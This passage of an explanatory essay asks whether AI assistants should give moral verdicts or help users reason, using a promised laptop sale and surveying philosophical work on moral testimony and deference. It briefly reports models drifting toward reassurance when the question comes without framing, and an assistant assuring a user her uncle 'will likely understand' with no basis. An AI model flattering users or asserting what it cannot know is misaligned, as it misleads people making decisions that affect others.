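# Should AI assistants give moral verdicts or help users reason for themselves?

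## What an assistant can do when asked a moral question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that use large language models to answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them moral questions, such as whether they treated a colleague unfairly, whether they may break a promise, or what they owe a parent. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 52 users' chat histories, found that people hand over more of their personal judgments to assistants than they realise. An assistant can answer a moral question with a moral verdict, which is a statement that a particular act is right, wrong, permitted or required, or it can help the user work the matter out. Philosophers were debating whether something goes wrong when an adult takes another person's word for what is right well before AI assistants existed.

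Suppose a user has agreed to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200. Before she hands it over, she finds a buyer online who will pay $300, and she asks an assistant what to do. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used this dilemma in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* to study how adults respond to moral advice from AI. They chose it because people plausibly do ask assistants about such things.

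The assistant has six replies open to it.

- It can decline. This is a personal matter, it says, and she should decide for herself or talk to someone she trusts.
- It can give a bare verdict: she ought to sell the laptop to her uncle. Nothing else follows.
- It can give a verdict with reasons. She ought to sell to her uncle because he is counting on the agreement, and because a promise is worth little if it lapses at the first better offer.
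- It can lay out considerations on both sides without a verdict. Her uncle is relying on her; on the other hand $100 may matter a good deal to her, and she could always ask him to release her from the deal. There it stops.
- It can ask questions only. Has her uncle made plans around the laptop? What would she think if he had found a cheaper one and backed out?
- It can ask for her own view first and then give its own, pointing out where the two differ.

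The same kind of reply can support either choice. The experimenters' materials include fluent reasons for both: keeping the promise "reinforces trust and integrity", while selling online lets her "capitalize on a fair market opportunity". A reply's length also doesn't show whether it gives reasons. One of the experimenters' messages recommends that she "pursue the choice where you sell the laptop for more money" and then restates the facts of the case for several sentences, so it looks like an explanation but gives only a verdict.

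Sympathy can also be mistaken for a verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives instructions for scoring replies to people who ask whether they were, or would be, in the wrong. Under those instructions, telling someone that her feelings are fine does not count as saying the act is fine, if the act is what she asked about. So "anyone would be tempted by $300" does not answer the laptop question. The instructions also put refusals and requests for more information into a single leftover class. That makes sense for counting how many verdicts go each way, but it would be a mistake when comparing the six replies because, unlike a refusal, a good question gives the user something to work with.

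### Which reply the user gets

Much depends on how the user asks. Cheng and colleagues distinguish requests that treat the AI as an "evaluator" ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") from requests that treat it as a "deliberator", where the user asks what to consider in judging whether the criticism was fair. The laptop user can likewise ask whether selling online would be wrong, or what to think about before deciding.

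The instructions around the question matter at least as much. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models released in 2024 and 2025 everyday dilemmas posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the prompt demanded a verdict followed by an explanation, 38.2% of the judgments put the fault on the narrator alone. When the models received the story with no instructions, that figure fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies offered reassurance and practical tips instead of a verdict. Another model sorted these free-form replies, and two people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only about two thirds of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable even if the percentages are not. Giving a model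 no instructions about moral questions is therefore still a choice by the developer, and with these models it favoured comforting the person who asks.

Users say they want a mixture. Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 participants how an AI should respond to subjective personal questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance between telling them what to do and helping them reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help, and six leaned towards being told. The participants had just looked at a report on how often they asked AI to decide things for them, which some found uncomfortable, so embarrassment may partly explain the preference for help.

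Proposals for machines that give moral advice predate the current assistants. Work on machine morality had concentrated on systems that make moral decisions themselves, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes the later turn to systems that advise a human. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an AI that would monitor, prompt and advise people on their moral behaviour. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, modelled their "artificial moral advisor" on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's judge, their advisor would take its principles from the user, questioning her first if necessary, and then tell her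 which option fits them best. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2017) instead proposed a machine that presents moral arguments. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises more recent proposals for an advisor that prompts reflection rather than acting as an arbiter.

### Testimony, deference and advice

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses "moral testimony" for testimony about a moral matter, and "pure moral testimony" for such testimony given without reasons. The bare verdict on the laptop is pure moral testimony, while the verdict with reasons is moral testimony but not pure. Telling the user that laptops of this model sell for $300 is ordinary testimony about prices, however much it matters to the decision. Questions don't explicitly contain testimony, but a sufficiently leading one ("How will your uncle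 feel when you break your word?") comes close.

An assistant offers testimony, and the user may or may not defer to it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions, and defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis that someone believes it. Suppose the assistant tells the user to keep the agreement, and she had not considered her uncle's side. Now she pictures him turning down other laptops because he had her word, and this convinces her. The assistant's reply prompted her belief but no longer sustains it, so on Howell's definition she is not deferring, even if she would never have reached that belief alone.

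One way to tell whether a user deferred to an assistant or reasoned for herself is to see whether she keeps her view after learning that the assistant was unreliable. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024), an earlier paper by the lead author of the laptop experiments, compares two ways Sonja could learn from Rahij that it is raining: he can tell her, or he can point at the window. If Rahij turns out to be unreliable, Sonja loses her reason to believe it is raining only if she took his word for it. Similarly, suppose the laptop user discovers that the assistant misread her message and thought the uncle was the one offering $300. She was deferring if she then loses her conviction that she should keep her promise, but not if she still holds it and can explain why.

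So no reply guarantees deference or rules it out. A user may think the question through after getting a bare verdict, or act on a verdict without taking in the excellent reasons that came with it. She can even defer about the reasons, repeating that her uncle "relied on her" because the assistant said this was what mattered. She may also half see the point and half trust the assistant. Some philosophers speak of deference only when someone else's word overrides a person's own reasons. In the laptop experiments, Landes and colleagues count it as deference whenever someone gives the testimony considerable weight. Their broader definition seems better for studying assistants, because the strict one would leave out every user who partly sees the point.

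Howell also separates cases of deference by what the person defers about. The user might conclude that she must sell to her uncle because the assistant tells her he has a legal claim to the laptop. Few people would object to her relying on its knowledge of law. She might instead care about both keeping her word and paying off a debt, and ask which should win by her own standards. Or she might see no reason why a promise should bind her, but accept that it does because the assistant says so. Howell finds each case more troubling than the one before. In the last, his concern is that she adopts a basic value that nothing in her own outlook supports. He also distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action. She could hand the laptop to her uncle because the assistant said so, yet have no opinion on whether she had to, and someone who looked only at her actions would miss this.

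Hills thinks taking moral advice is unobjectionable, unlike trusting pure moral testimony, because it involves critically assessing what someone has said. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that advice is simply testimony about what to do, and that people often seek it because they do not trust their own assessment. In one of her examples, a couple want to know whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend because they stand to gain if the answer is yes. The laptop user is in the same position, since she will be $100 better off if selling online turns out to be fine. If she scrutinises the assistant's advice for long enough, she may talk herself out of following it.

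Sliwa is right about the danger, and probably right about how people use the word. But Hills's narrower sense is more useful for judging an assistant, because it distinguishes users who weigh a recommendation from those who just adopt it, and designers can influence which of the two users do.

Whether it is sensible to adopt a recommendation depends on how reliable its source is on the question asked, and calibrated trust rises and falls with that reliability. An assistant may be very good on second-hand prices and quite good on what promises generally require, yet badly placed to know whether the user's uncle would mind, because it has heard about him only from the user, who has $100 at stake. One of the experimenters' messages nevertheless assures her that her uncle "will likely understand". A user with calibrated trust would accept the assistant's judgment on the price but ask her uncle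 whether he would mind.

### Three standards for the reply

One can judge an assistant's reply by whether the resulting decision is right for the people it affects, whether the user understands why it is right, and whether she can judge the next case alone. A reply can do well on one of these and badly on another.

If the assistant gives only a verdict and she follows it, her uncle gets the laptop at the price they agreed. That is a good result for him, but she may have no idea why it was the right thing to do. Hills separates right action from morally worthy action, which is right action for the right reasons. Someone who gives customers the correct change only because she was told to does the right thing, but her action isn't morally worthy. Suppose that a month later the user offers a friend her spare room, and then a stranger offers more rent. If the assistant is unavailable, she is no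 better able to decide than she was before. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues make this point about any advisor that recommends without explaining. They also raise a separate worry, that someone who stops exercising her moral judgment may lose some of the skill she already had.

If the assistant only asks questions, she may think hard about the agreement, decide that family will forgive her, and sell the laptop online. She gets practice in moral reasoning, but her uncle loses the laptop. Howell thinks there is something less than ideal about people who defer, but still holds that they should almost always defer when finding the answer themselves would be burdensome, because otherwise they seriously risk acting wrongly. An assistant that withholds a verdict for the user's own good takes that risk with someone else's interests. The uncle's loss here is modest,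 but it would be greater if he had already given away his old computer and needed one for work on Monday.

On Hills's account, understanding why an act is wrong is partly being able to judge similar cases, but a person can follow an explanation without gaining that ability. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism and can sometimes see why a remark was sexist once somebody explains it, but who is bad at applying the word to new cases. The laptop user may likewise agree with an explanation about reliance and promises, then fail to notice that she has done the same thing again when she offers a neighbour her bicycle, saying "it's yours if you want it", and sells it to someone else. Or she may be able to judge the bicycle case herself and still ask the assistant out of habit.

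The assistant can try to meet all three standards together by asking for her view before giving its own. She has to form her own judgment, and a second opinion still protects her uncle before she acts. This works only if she takes the question seriously. A user in a hurry will type anything to get to the verdict, so the question only delays it.

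## What may be missing from a moral belief taken on trust

Suppose the assistant tells the user in a hurry to sell the laptop to her uncle, without giving a reason, and she believes it. Suppose too that the assistant is reliable about promises and she has good reason to think so. If it had told her the going price of second-hand laptops, she would know the price, so it seems that she now knows what she ought to do. Yet many philosophers, known as pessimists about moral deference, think something is wrong with taking its word on this question, though optimists disagree.

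Hills traces the puzzle to three assumptions: that there is moral knowledge, that testimony can pass it on, and that it is always worth having. Denying that there is moral knowledge doesn't fit how people who refuse moral testimony behave. Someone who thought there were no moral truths ought to stop making moral judgments, but a person who won't take a friend's word on whether to eat meat usually wants to make up her own mind.

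The second assumption is harder to reject than it looks. Some moral knowledge is a skill that a description won't teach, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising, but a friend can still tell you that you ought to act that way. One might also object that reliable moral advisors are hard to find. Hills replies that you only need someone who is right about the question at hand, and that general doubts about people's moral judgment apply to your own as well.

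Howell gives a counterexample to explanations based on the source's reliability. Suppose you lose your moral beliefs to amnesia and then discover that you used to think abortion was wrong. Readopting the belief on that basis seems strange, though it would be sensible to trust your past self about your wife's name. You have no reason to think your past self was trying to manipulate you or was a worse judge than you are now. So the oddity remains without the usual worries about the source, which leaves the third assumption to question. Perhaps the laptop user can get moral knowledge from the assistant but needs something more than knowledge.

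Sliwa suspects that much of the puzzle comes from the examples. In one, Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive new suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child. Sam's serious failing is that he needed to ask. Other examples concern disputed questions, where no source is obviously reliable, or suggest that the person asking wants to escape responsibility. Hills grants that these factors explain some of the oddity but leaves open whether they explain all of it.

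*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) suggests that they don't, by comparing moral questions with working out a tip. You can let a friend work out the tip because you can't be bothered, even if you could do it yourself, but people expect you at least to try to reason through a moral question first. The laptop user who asks the assistant just to save time isn't ignorant of basic morality, and her question isn't especially controversial, but it still seems that she should have tried to answer it herself first.

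### Hills's six abilities

Hills thinks that what she lacks is moral understanding, and sets out what it takes as a list of abilities, which first appeared in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In the laptop case, the user understands why selling online would be wrong if she believes that it would be wrong, believes that her uncle's reliance on her promise is what makes it wrong, and can, in the right sort of circumstances, do six things:

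1. She can follow the explanation when someone else gives it.
2. She can explain it in her own words.
3. She can get from the reason to the verdict. Given only that she has promised her uncle the laptop and that he is relying on her, she can conclude that selling it online would be wrong, or probably wrong.
4. She can do the same in a similar case. Suppose she has told a colleague that she will cover his Saturday shift, he has bought train tickets, and a friend now invites her to a party that day. She can conclude that she shouldn't drop the shift.
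5. She can get from the verdict to the reason. Given that selling online would be wrong, she picks out the promise as the explanation and not, say, the risk of meeting a stranger.
6. She can do that in the similar case too. Given that dropping the shift would be wrong, she can say why.

A user who has received only a verdict may have none of these abilities in this case. If the verdict came with reasons, she can repeat them, which will look like the second and fifth abilities. But repeating them won't help her with the Saturday shift, which nobody has told her anything about. Hills accordingly allows that someone who has learned from a reliable source why an act is wrong can know why it is wrong without understanding why.

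Understanding why an act is wrong also requires that it be wrong. If the assistant persuades the user to sell online with a fluent speech about market opportunities, when she ought to have kept her promise, she doesn't understand why selling was right, because it wasn't. This is true even if she can put the speech in her own words and apply it to new cases. A persuasive assistant with bad judgment could therefore make users very good at explaining and applying its mistakes.

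Hills compares moral understanding to know-how. You can hear an excellent account of how to swim and still sink, and telling someone why promises matter doesn't usually give her the ability to judge promises, which takes practice. In a later paper, Hills distinguishes teaching by "transmission", in which the learner takes the teacher's word and ends up with second-hand knowledge, from teaching by "propagation", which gives her first-hand knowledge. An assistant that asks whether the uncle has made plans around the laptop, and waits for the answer, is attempting propagation.

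Part of the value of moral understanding is practical, since someone who has it will judge more cases correctly. The rest concerns moral worth, which Hills explains with Kant's two shopkeepers. Both give customers the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the first does something morally worthy. A third person might give the right change only because someone told her to. Her motives may be perfectly good, but Hills still denies her action moral worth, because she responded to what she was told and not to what makes the act right.

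Moral understanding also matters to virtue. Hills describes the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", and *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* points out in its abstract that this is different from merely having access to one. A user with an assistant on her phone has access to a compass at best. She can still talk the laptop problem through with the assistant, since for Hills weighing advice exercises moral understanding.

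### Whether acting on trust can have moral worth

Some philosophers think Hills is too hard on people who act on trust. Hills discusses an objection from Markovits based on medical advice. A doctor with good evidence that a medicine will work has a reason to prescribe it. If she tells you to take it, you have a good reason to take it, and if you take it for that reason, you seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. The objection is that moral advice should work the same way. Hills replies that the doctor responds to facts about the medicine while you respond to the doctor, and that a theory of moral worth should reflect the same difference between a good moral advisor and the person who follows her advice. It should, but a theory could do that by giving the follower less credit rather than none.

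Howell objects that when someone learns a moral truth by testimony, the testimony needn't be her reason for acting. Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said lying is wrong, and Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sliwa's (2015) theory of moral worth fits Sally well. On this theory, an action is morally worthy if the person acts out of concern for doing what is right and knows that the action is right. The laptop user who hands over the laptop because it is the right thing to do would then deserve full credit, even if she knows it's right only because a reliable assistant told her.

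Hills and Sliwa disagree about what the right reason is. For Sliwa it can be that the act is right, while for Hills it has to be whatever makes the act right, which here is that the uncle is relying on a promise. An assistant can often avoid the problem by giving that reason. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that testimony can pass on moral reasons and that people can then act for them. For example, if the assistant points out that her uncle is counting on her, she might hand over the laptop for that reason. Hills accepts that she can learn the reason this way, but denies that this lets her act for it, because testimony doesn't give her understanding.

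Hills's position is hard to believe in this example. Most adults have relied on someone's word and know why it matters, so the assistant has only reminded the user of something she already understands. Hills is more convincing when the reason means little to the user. If the assistant had told her that selling online would "undermine the institution of promising", she might well have repeated the phrase and acted on it with no idea why that would be bad.

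### A moral belief needs grounds

Nickel and Hopkins require people to be aware of the grounds of their moral beliefs, which sounds like a more modest demand than six abilities. Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, describes both views before arguing against their conclusion. Hopkins thinks that testimony can give someone moral knowledge, but that she shouldn't use it, because morality requires her to grasp the reasons for herself. Nickel holds that a moral agent has to act from a recognition of what morality requires. In Nickel's example, a friend asks you to lend him money for his rent. You have good reason to fear that he will spend it on drugs, so you ask your mother, who says that you should lend him the money only once he has got his life together. When he asks why you refused, "because my mother told me so" is a poor answer.

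The friend in this example has an interest in your reasons, apart from any good they do you. So does the uncle. If the user sells online on the assistant's advice, the uncle can reasonably expect to hear more than that the assistant said it was fine. If the verdict came with reasons, she could at least tell him those, but she might not be able to answer his next question. On this point Nickel is nearly as demanding as Hills. His list includes being able to state the reasons for a moral claim, apply it in the right circumstances, connect it with one's other beliefs and judge whether someone else is justified in making it.

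### Whether testimony can convey understanding

If an assistant could give the user understanding just by telling her more, a verdict with good enough reasons would solve all the problems raised so far. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it leaves no room for the importance of first-hand experience. Such experience does seem to matter with promises. Someone whose brother once sold a car he had promised her may see at once what the uncle stands to lose, even if she explains it badly.

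Boyd reports how Sliwa's view applies to testimony. In an example that assumes eating meat is wrong, Mary understands why it is wrong, while her friend Eleanor merely knows that it is. For Sliwa, the difference is that Mary knows more, including some crucial reasons, which she can tell Eleanor. Riaz also defends the view that moral understanding is a kind of knowledge, and considers an objection based on luck. If a history book gets the facts about Stalin's killings right by chance, its reader arguably doesn't *know* from it why Stalin was evil. Hills is inclined to think that the reader could still understand why. If Hills is right, a user could gain understanding from an unreliable assistant that happened to give a good explanation.

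But telling people more can't fully solve the problem. *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity* (Mogensen, 2015) criticises earlier explanations of what is wrong with moral deference, and Boyd quotes one of Mogensen's cases that challenges explanations that appeal to understanding. Danielle's friend tells her that a war is unjust and why, and Danielle trusts her friend about both. Her dependence on her friend's moral views seems as much of a problem as if she had been told only that the war is unjust. Either Danielle now understands why the war is unjust, in which case a lack of understanding wasn't the problem, or she doesn't, in which case people can be given reasons without gaining understanding.

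Boyd answers that it depends on what the listener already grasps. Boyd calls testimony "cooperative" when that prior grasp contributes significantly to the listener's understanding. Sarah knows that she mustn't hit her sister because it would hurt her, but she hasn't realized that her brother suffers too. After she hits him, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah can connect this to what she already grasps, and so comes to understand why it is wrong. In another example, Sascha, who thinks it wrong to eat intelligent animals, orders cuttlefish, and his sister tells him that he shouldn't because they're really smart. Sam on the lakeshore lacks the background we would expect in an adult, so his friend's advice can't give him the same kind of understanding. Danielle, on Boyd's reading, is relying almost entirely on her friend's thinking.

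It is less clear that Sarah's and Sascha's understanding comes from testimony. Boyd says it does, because Sarah would lose it if she stopped trusting her mother. He contrasts her with a logic student whose professor suggests trying a proof by contradiction. The student finds the proof and understands the theorem, and would keep that understanding even if the professor had said the first thing that came to mind. But Sarah seems rather like the student. Once it has struck her that her brother feels pain as her sister does, her mother's reliability no longer matters much. Sascha would change his mind if he stopped believing his sister, but he would lose a non-moral fact about cuttlefish. Boyd replies, correctly, that his sister also makes a moral claim, but it isn't clear that Sascha needs it.

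Fileva objects, in line with Howell's definition of deference, that someone who understands well enough why a moral claim is true no longer believes it on another person's word. She makes the same reply to Croce, who also thinks that testimony can convey understanding. Croce argues that in easy cases you grasp the reasons just by making sense of what you hear, as when someone tells you why he has to leave Rome today.

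Fileva is probably right about what to call these cases, but the label makes little difference to someone designing an assistant. Everyone in this dispute can agree that a few words sometimes help a listener understand more, depending on what she already grasps. The same sentence about reliance could complete one user's understanding but leave another able only to repeat it. An assistant can't tell which has happened unless it finds out what the user makes of the sentence. A question such as "Has he made plans around it?" works like the professor's hint. If it helps her see the point, her understanding doesn't rest on trusting the assistant.

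### Less than ideal is not a reason to refuse

If understanding can't come from testimony alone, should the user ignore the verdict? A virtuous person who turns down reliable testimony seems to be turning down knowledge, which looks irrational. Hills answers that understanding is a legitimate aim of inquiry in its own right, so it can be rational to pursue it even if that means giving up some knowledge.

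That explains why someone might prefer to work a problem out, but it doesn't show that listening would harm her. If the user has no idea why she should keep her promise, believing a reliable verdict can't reduce her understanding, and she may find it easier to work out the reasons once she knows the answer. If she already understands, hearing that a reliable source agrees won't take away her understanding, and it may stop her from talking herself out of keeping the promise when she thinks about the extra $100. The value of understanding gives her a reason to keep thinking after she hears the verdict, but no reason to avoid accepting it.

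In practice, a user who is given a moral verdict may see no point in thinking further, just as many students stop working on a problem once they have looked up the solution. Finding out whether users do stop would take experiments rather than arguments about the nature of understanding.

Hills concedes that trusting moral testimony is sometimes acceptable, though it is rarely what a virtuous person would do. In her analogy, a temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop. Some people who aren't temperate should try to do the same, because they will manage it and come closer to having the virtue, but others will fail and shouldn't try. Likewise, some people should work on their moral understanding by using what they have, perhaps with a wise person's advice, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do and follow that person's instructions.

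Crisp similarly argues that pessimism is best understood as the view that there is always something to be said against relying on moral testimony, though relying on it may still be right overall. This claim is much weaker than the word "pessimism" suggests, and cases in which people plainly ought to defer don't refute it.

### "Google Morals" and the integrated person

Howell's imaginary app, "Google Morals", is useful because we can suppose that it is always right and that everybody knows this. Howell still thinks that people who rely on it are missing something, but doesn't think that what they lack is understanding. Howell uses four imaginary people to try to show this.

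Sam has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good, and one attacking it. He can explain what either side would say about almost anything. When he has to decide whether to kill a healthy man, Harold, and use his organs to save five people, he asks the app which theory is true, and it answers that utilitarianism is. Urkel is just as learned but has no moral intuitions. He has to ask the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and from its answer he can reason to any other moral conclusion. If the app is right, Sam and Urkel can both pass Hills's six tests, yet they still seem to lack something.

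Alastair and Ursula lack understanding but seem to have what Sam and Urkel are missing. Alastair has strong intuitions and a well-developed theory, but he has made a subtle philosophical mistake. Some of his verdicts are therefore false, so he can't count as understanding why they are true. Ursula has no theory and explains herself poorly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell concludes that Hills has identified something important but hasn't found what is wrong with deference.

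His own proposal starts from the idea that a virtue is more than a habit of acting well. A generous person gives, wants to give, is glad to have given, and has beliefs about giving that fit with all of this. A belief taken on someone else's word tends to be disconnected from the rest of a person's character. If a person has to ask, that may show she lacked the relevant feelings. When she acts on the answer, her action doesn't come from her own generosity or honesty, even if she has some. The belief may also do little to change her feelings or correct her other beliefs, since she doesn't know the reasons for it.

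Howell compares this to accepting on good authority that *Aida* is a great opera while feeling nothing when you hear it. The laptop user might likewise accept that she ought to sell to her uncle, and do it, but resent him for the $100. The proposal also explains the amnesia case, because your old belief about abortion may have fitted the person you were but not the person who has just discovered it.

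Hills doubts that testimony is especially to blame when a moral belief fails to connect with a person's other beliefs or motivate them. You can "just see" for yourself that you ought to help the needy and not care much, or have a firm intuition about stem cell research that connects with nothing else you believe. Something a friend tells you, meanwhile, may fit well with your other moral beliefs and move you to act. Believing a reliable source could also be a first step, with integration coming later. These are good objections to the claim that deference always leaves a belief isolated, but Howell claims only that nothing guarantees integration, and that a fully integrated belief probably no longer rests on someone's word.

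Dishaw (2024) makes an argument that gives Howell some support, although Dishaw draws a different conclusion from it. *The Object of Moral Understanding* describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. He can explain exactly why this would be wrong, but he doesn't see that as a reason not to do it. Dishaw argues that this is partly a failure of understanding and not just of motivation, and compares him with a second manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but gives in to the lure of the profit. The first manager never reaches that conclusion. So a user could explain perfectly why selling online would be wrong and still not grasp that this bears on what to do with the laptop.

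Dishaw also describes a journalist, Anna, who is about to leave for a dangerous region. She weighs her parents' sleepless nights against the lie she would have to tell them, and decides to lie. Suppose this is the wrong decision. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, and she doesn't understand why she should tell the truth, because she doesn't believe she should. Yet she understands a good deal about her situation. An assistant that looked only at her verdict would treat her like someone who had never thought about her parents, and would probably tell her things she already knew.

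### Authenticity

Mogensen attributes the discomfort about moral deference to the ideal of authenticity, or being true to oneself. Moral beliefs are more central to who someone is than beliefs about prices or train times, so people care more that their moral beliefs are their own. This explains why Danielle's case remains troubling after her friend gives her the reasons, since she has taken those from her friend too.

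Fileva objects that authenticity matters only once moral requirements are met. If systematic deference gave us the best chance of acting rightly, authenticity would be a poor excuse for refusing, so it can't explain why we don't defer systematically. The laptop user can't excuse breaking her promise by telling her uncle that she wanted to be authentic. But Fileva also notes that Mogensen is asking only why people are uneasy about deference, not whether they ought to discourage it. People can be attached to an ideal even when what they give up for it matters more, and the title of Mogensen's paper does call the value of authenticity "uncertain".

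### Fileva's alternative

Fileva rejects what she takes to be the four main explanations of pessimism, which appeal to understanding, affect, virtue and autonomy. She is still a moderate pessimist. She holds that moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", so it needs a justification in each case, though often there is one. She sees no such presumption against letting other people do our ordinary factual reasoning for us.

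Fileva's main argument against the first three explanations is that we accept the same defects in people who haven't deferred to anyone. Most people judge some versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five, differently from others and can't say why, yet few philosophers object to their relying on intuition. So a lack of understanding can't be what is wrong with deference. The affect explanation, which Fileva takes from Enoch, is that we expect people to respond emotionally to whatever makes an act right or wrong. But someone may judge a distant disaster terrible without feeling distraught, and nobody thinks they formed that belief improperly. A perfectly wise person might not defer, but they wouldn't rely on an unexplained gut feeling either, and we let people do that.

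The autonomy explanation, which Fileva attributes to Driver, is that people who defer don't govern themselves. Fileva answers that they still choose whom to trust. Howell agrees that deferring can be a free choice, and adds that our actions depend on many outside factors and are still our own.

These arguments work better against some pessimists than others. Hills could accept that an unexplained intuition is also second best. Crisp thinks pessimism says only that something counts against deference. If so, it's no objection to pessimism that the same thing counts against other ways of forming moral beliefs. Fileva's point about social expectations is stronger. We accept "it just seems wrong to me" from an adult in a way that we don't accept "Beth told me it was wrong", and none of the four explanations accounts for that difference.

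Fileva's own explanation is that we treat working out what is right as everyone's job. We leave physics to specialists because we expect that to get us to the truth, but we expect every competent adult to contribute arguments and intuitions about morality. We also discourage appeals to moral authority so that people stay able to contribute. Fileva limits this claim to Western societies, and she recognises that some religious and traditional communities within them see things differently. Her example of people who aren't doing their part is two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V*, who decline to judge whether the king's war is just because they think their obedience clears them of any crime.

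Fileva also thinks, more tentatively, that the practice is good. Even the wisest authority will miss some perspectives, and might turn out to be selfish. There may also be something undignified about a life of deference. She quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who reflects, "I can't even say I made my own mistakes," after trusting his employer's judgment for decades.

Fileva was writing about people who defer to other people, but her argument seems to apply more strongly to people who defer to assistants. If a million users take their verdicts from the same model, the community hears the same opinion from all of them. That could be bad for everyone even if the model is a better judge than most of its users, because the few who would have noticed its mistakes may no longer be looking for them. How much a community loses depends on how different its members' mistakes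 are and on whether anyone listens to those members. Fileva doesn't try to measure either.

The accounts thus imply different ways for an assistant to answer. Of these philosophers, only Howell, with his imaginary app, was writing about machines, so the table's answers about reasons and questions are inferences from their views.

| Account | What is missing | Does adding reasons to the verdict repair it? | Does questioning the user repair it? |
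|---|---|---|---|
| Hills: understanding | The ability to explain the verdict and judge similar cases | Partly; she still needs practice | Yes, if she practises on new cases and has something to work with |
| Nickel and Hopkins: grounds | Her own grasp of the reasons | Often, if she sees their force and doesn't just repeat them | Yes, if the questions lead her to the reasons |
| Sliwa: knowing right from wrong | At most, further moral knowledge | Yes, if the reasons tell her enough | Only if she can find the answer |
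| Howell: virtue | A fit between the belief and her feelings, motives and other beliefs | Partly; reasons may connect it to her other beliefs but leave her feelings unchanged | Sometimes, by drawing on feelings she already has |
| Mogensen: authenticity | A belief that is her own | Not if she takes the reasons on trust too | Usually, unless the questions push her towards an answer |
| Fileva: shared moral reasoning | Her own contribution to working out what is right | Only if she assesses the reasons herself | Yes, if she answers with her own judgment |

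## When a moral verdict is worth taking, and whether AI verdicts qualify

Most pessimists accept that some people should take a moral verdict on trust. Hills reports wide agreement that children may do so, and perhaps also adults with good reason to think their own judgment is too biased or flawed. So it matters which adults these are, which questions they should defer on, and whether they could defer to an AI system.

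### People who should listen

The best-known example of such an adult is Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. In Karen Jones's (1999) story, he has lived for two years in a cooperative house where every member must approve each new member. His housemates have vetoed several men as sexist, and when he can't see what the women in the house see, the vetoes look unjust to him. He moves out because he thinks it would be irresponsible just to trust their judgment, but Jones thinks he should have believed them.

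Wiland (1999), reviewing Jones's paper, doubts that Peter would be taking anyone's word on a moral question. Perhaps the women tell him only the ordinary fact that an applicant treats men and women differently, and he uses his own principles to conclude that the applicant is sexist. Jones answers that almost all our norms for dealing with one another depend on gender. To reach that conclusion, Peter would therefore have to judge which differences in treatment are unjustified, which he is bad at.

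Wiland would also rather talk about taking advice, which means trusting someone's judgment about what to do. Jones replies that a person who gives such advice must presume to know a good deal about the rest of your values, so it mostly suits people who are close, except in cases where anyone ought to do the same thing. Telling you that an applicant is sexist doesn't require this knowledge. An assistant knows its user from a few sentences, so it is in a better position to tell the laptop user that people shouldn't normally back out of a deal someone is relying on than to tell her what she should do, all things considered.

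Cases like Peter's are common. Sliwa gives two ordinary reasons for thinking someone else is better placed to judge. The first is bias. Susan suspects her friends are bullying a new girl, but she knows she makes excuses for them. If she tries to correct for this herself, she may overcorrect and make a fuss about harmless jokes. The second is skill. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which takes practice on many cases. Someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice than an only child.

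When deference still looks bad, as it does with Sam and the drowning child, Sliwa blames the person's ignorance, not the asking. Another of her characters, Ron, is angry with Tamara and asks his rabbi whether he may kill her. It is alarming that he needs to ask, but since he does, asking is the best thing he can do. Sliwa compares him to a severely colour-blind person, who needn't be good at picking advisers because almost anyone sees colours better. She also shows that the same oddity appears in non-moral cases. Mark, a sexist, has met plenty of clever women and still has to ask a male friend whether women are less intelligent than men, yet nobody concludes from this that testimony about intelligence is defective.

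Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, objects that people in Sliwa's everyday cases are partly asking about facts, such as how the parents will react to being asked for more money, and partly looking for approval of a decision they have nearly made. That is often true of real conversations, but Sliwa anticipates the point about facts. A couple may know exactly how the parents would react and still wonder whether it would be fair to ask.

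### Deferring when understanding is not available

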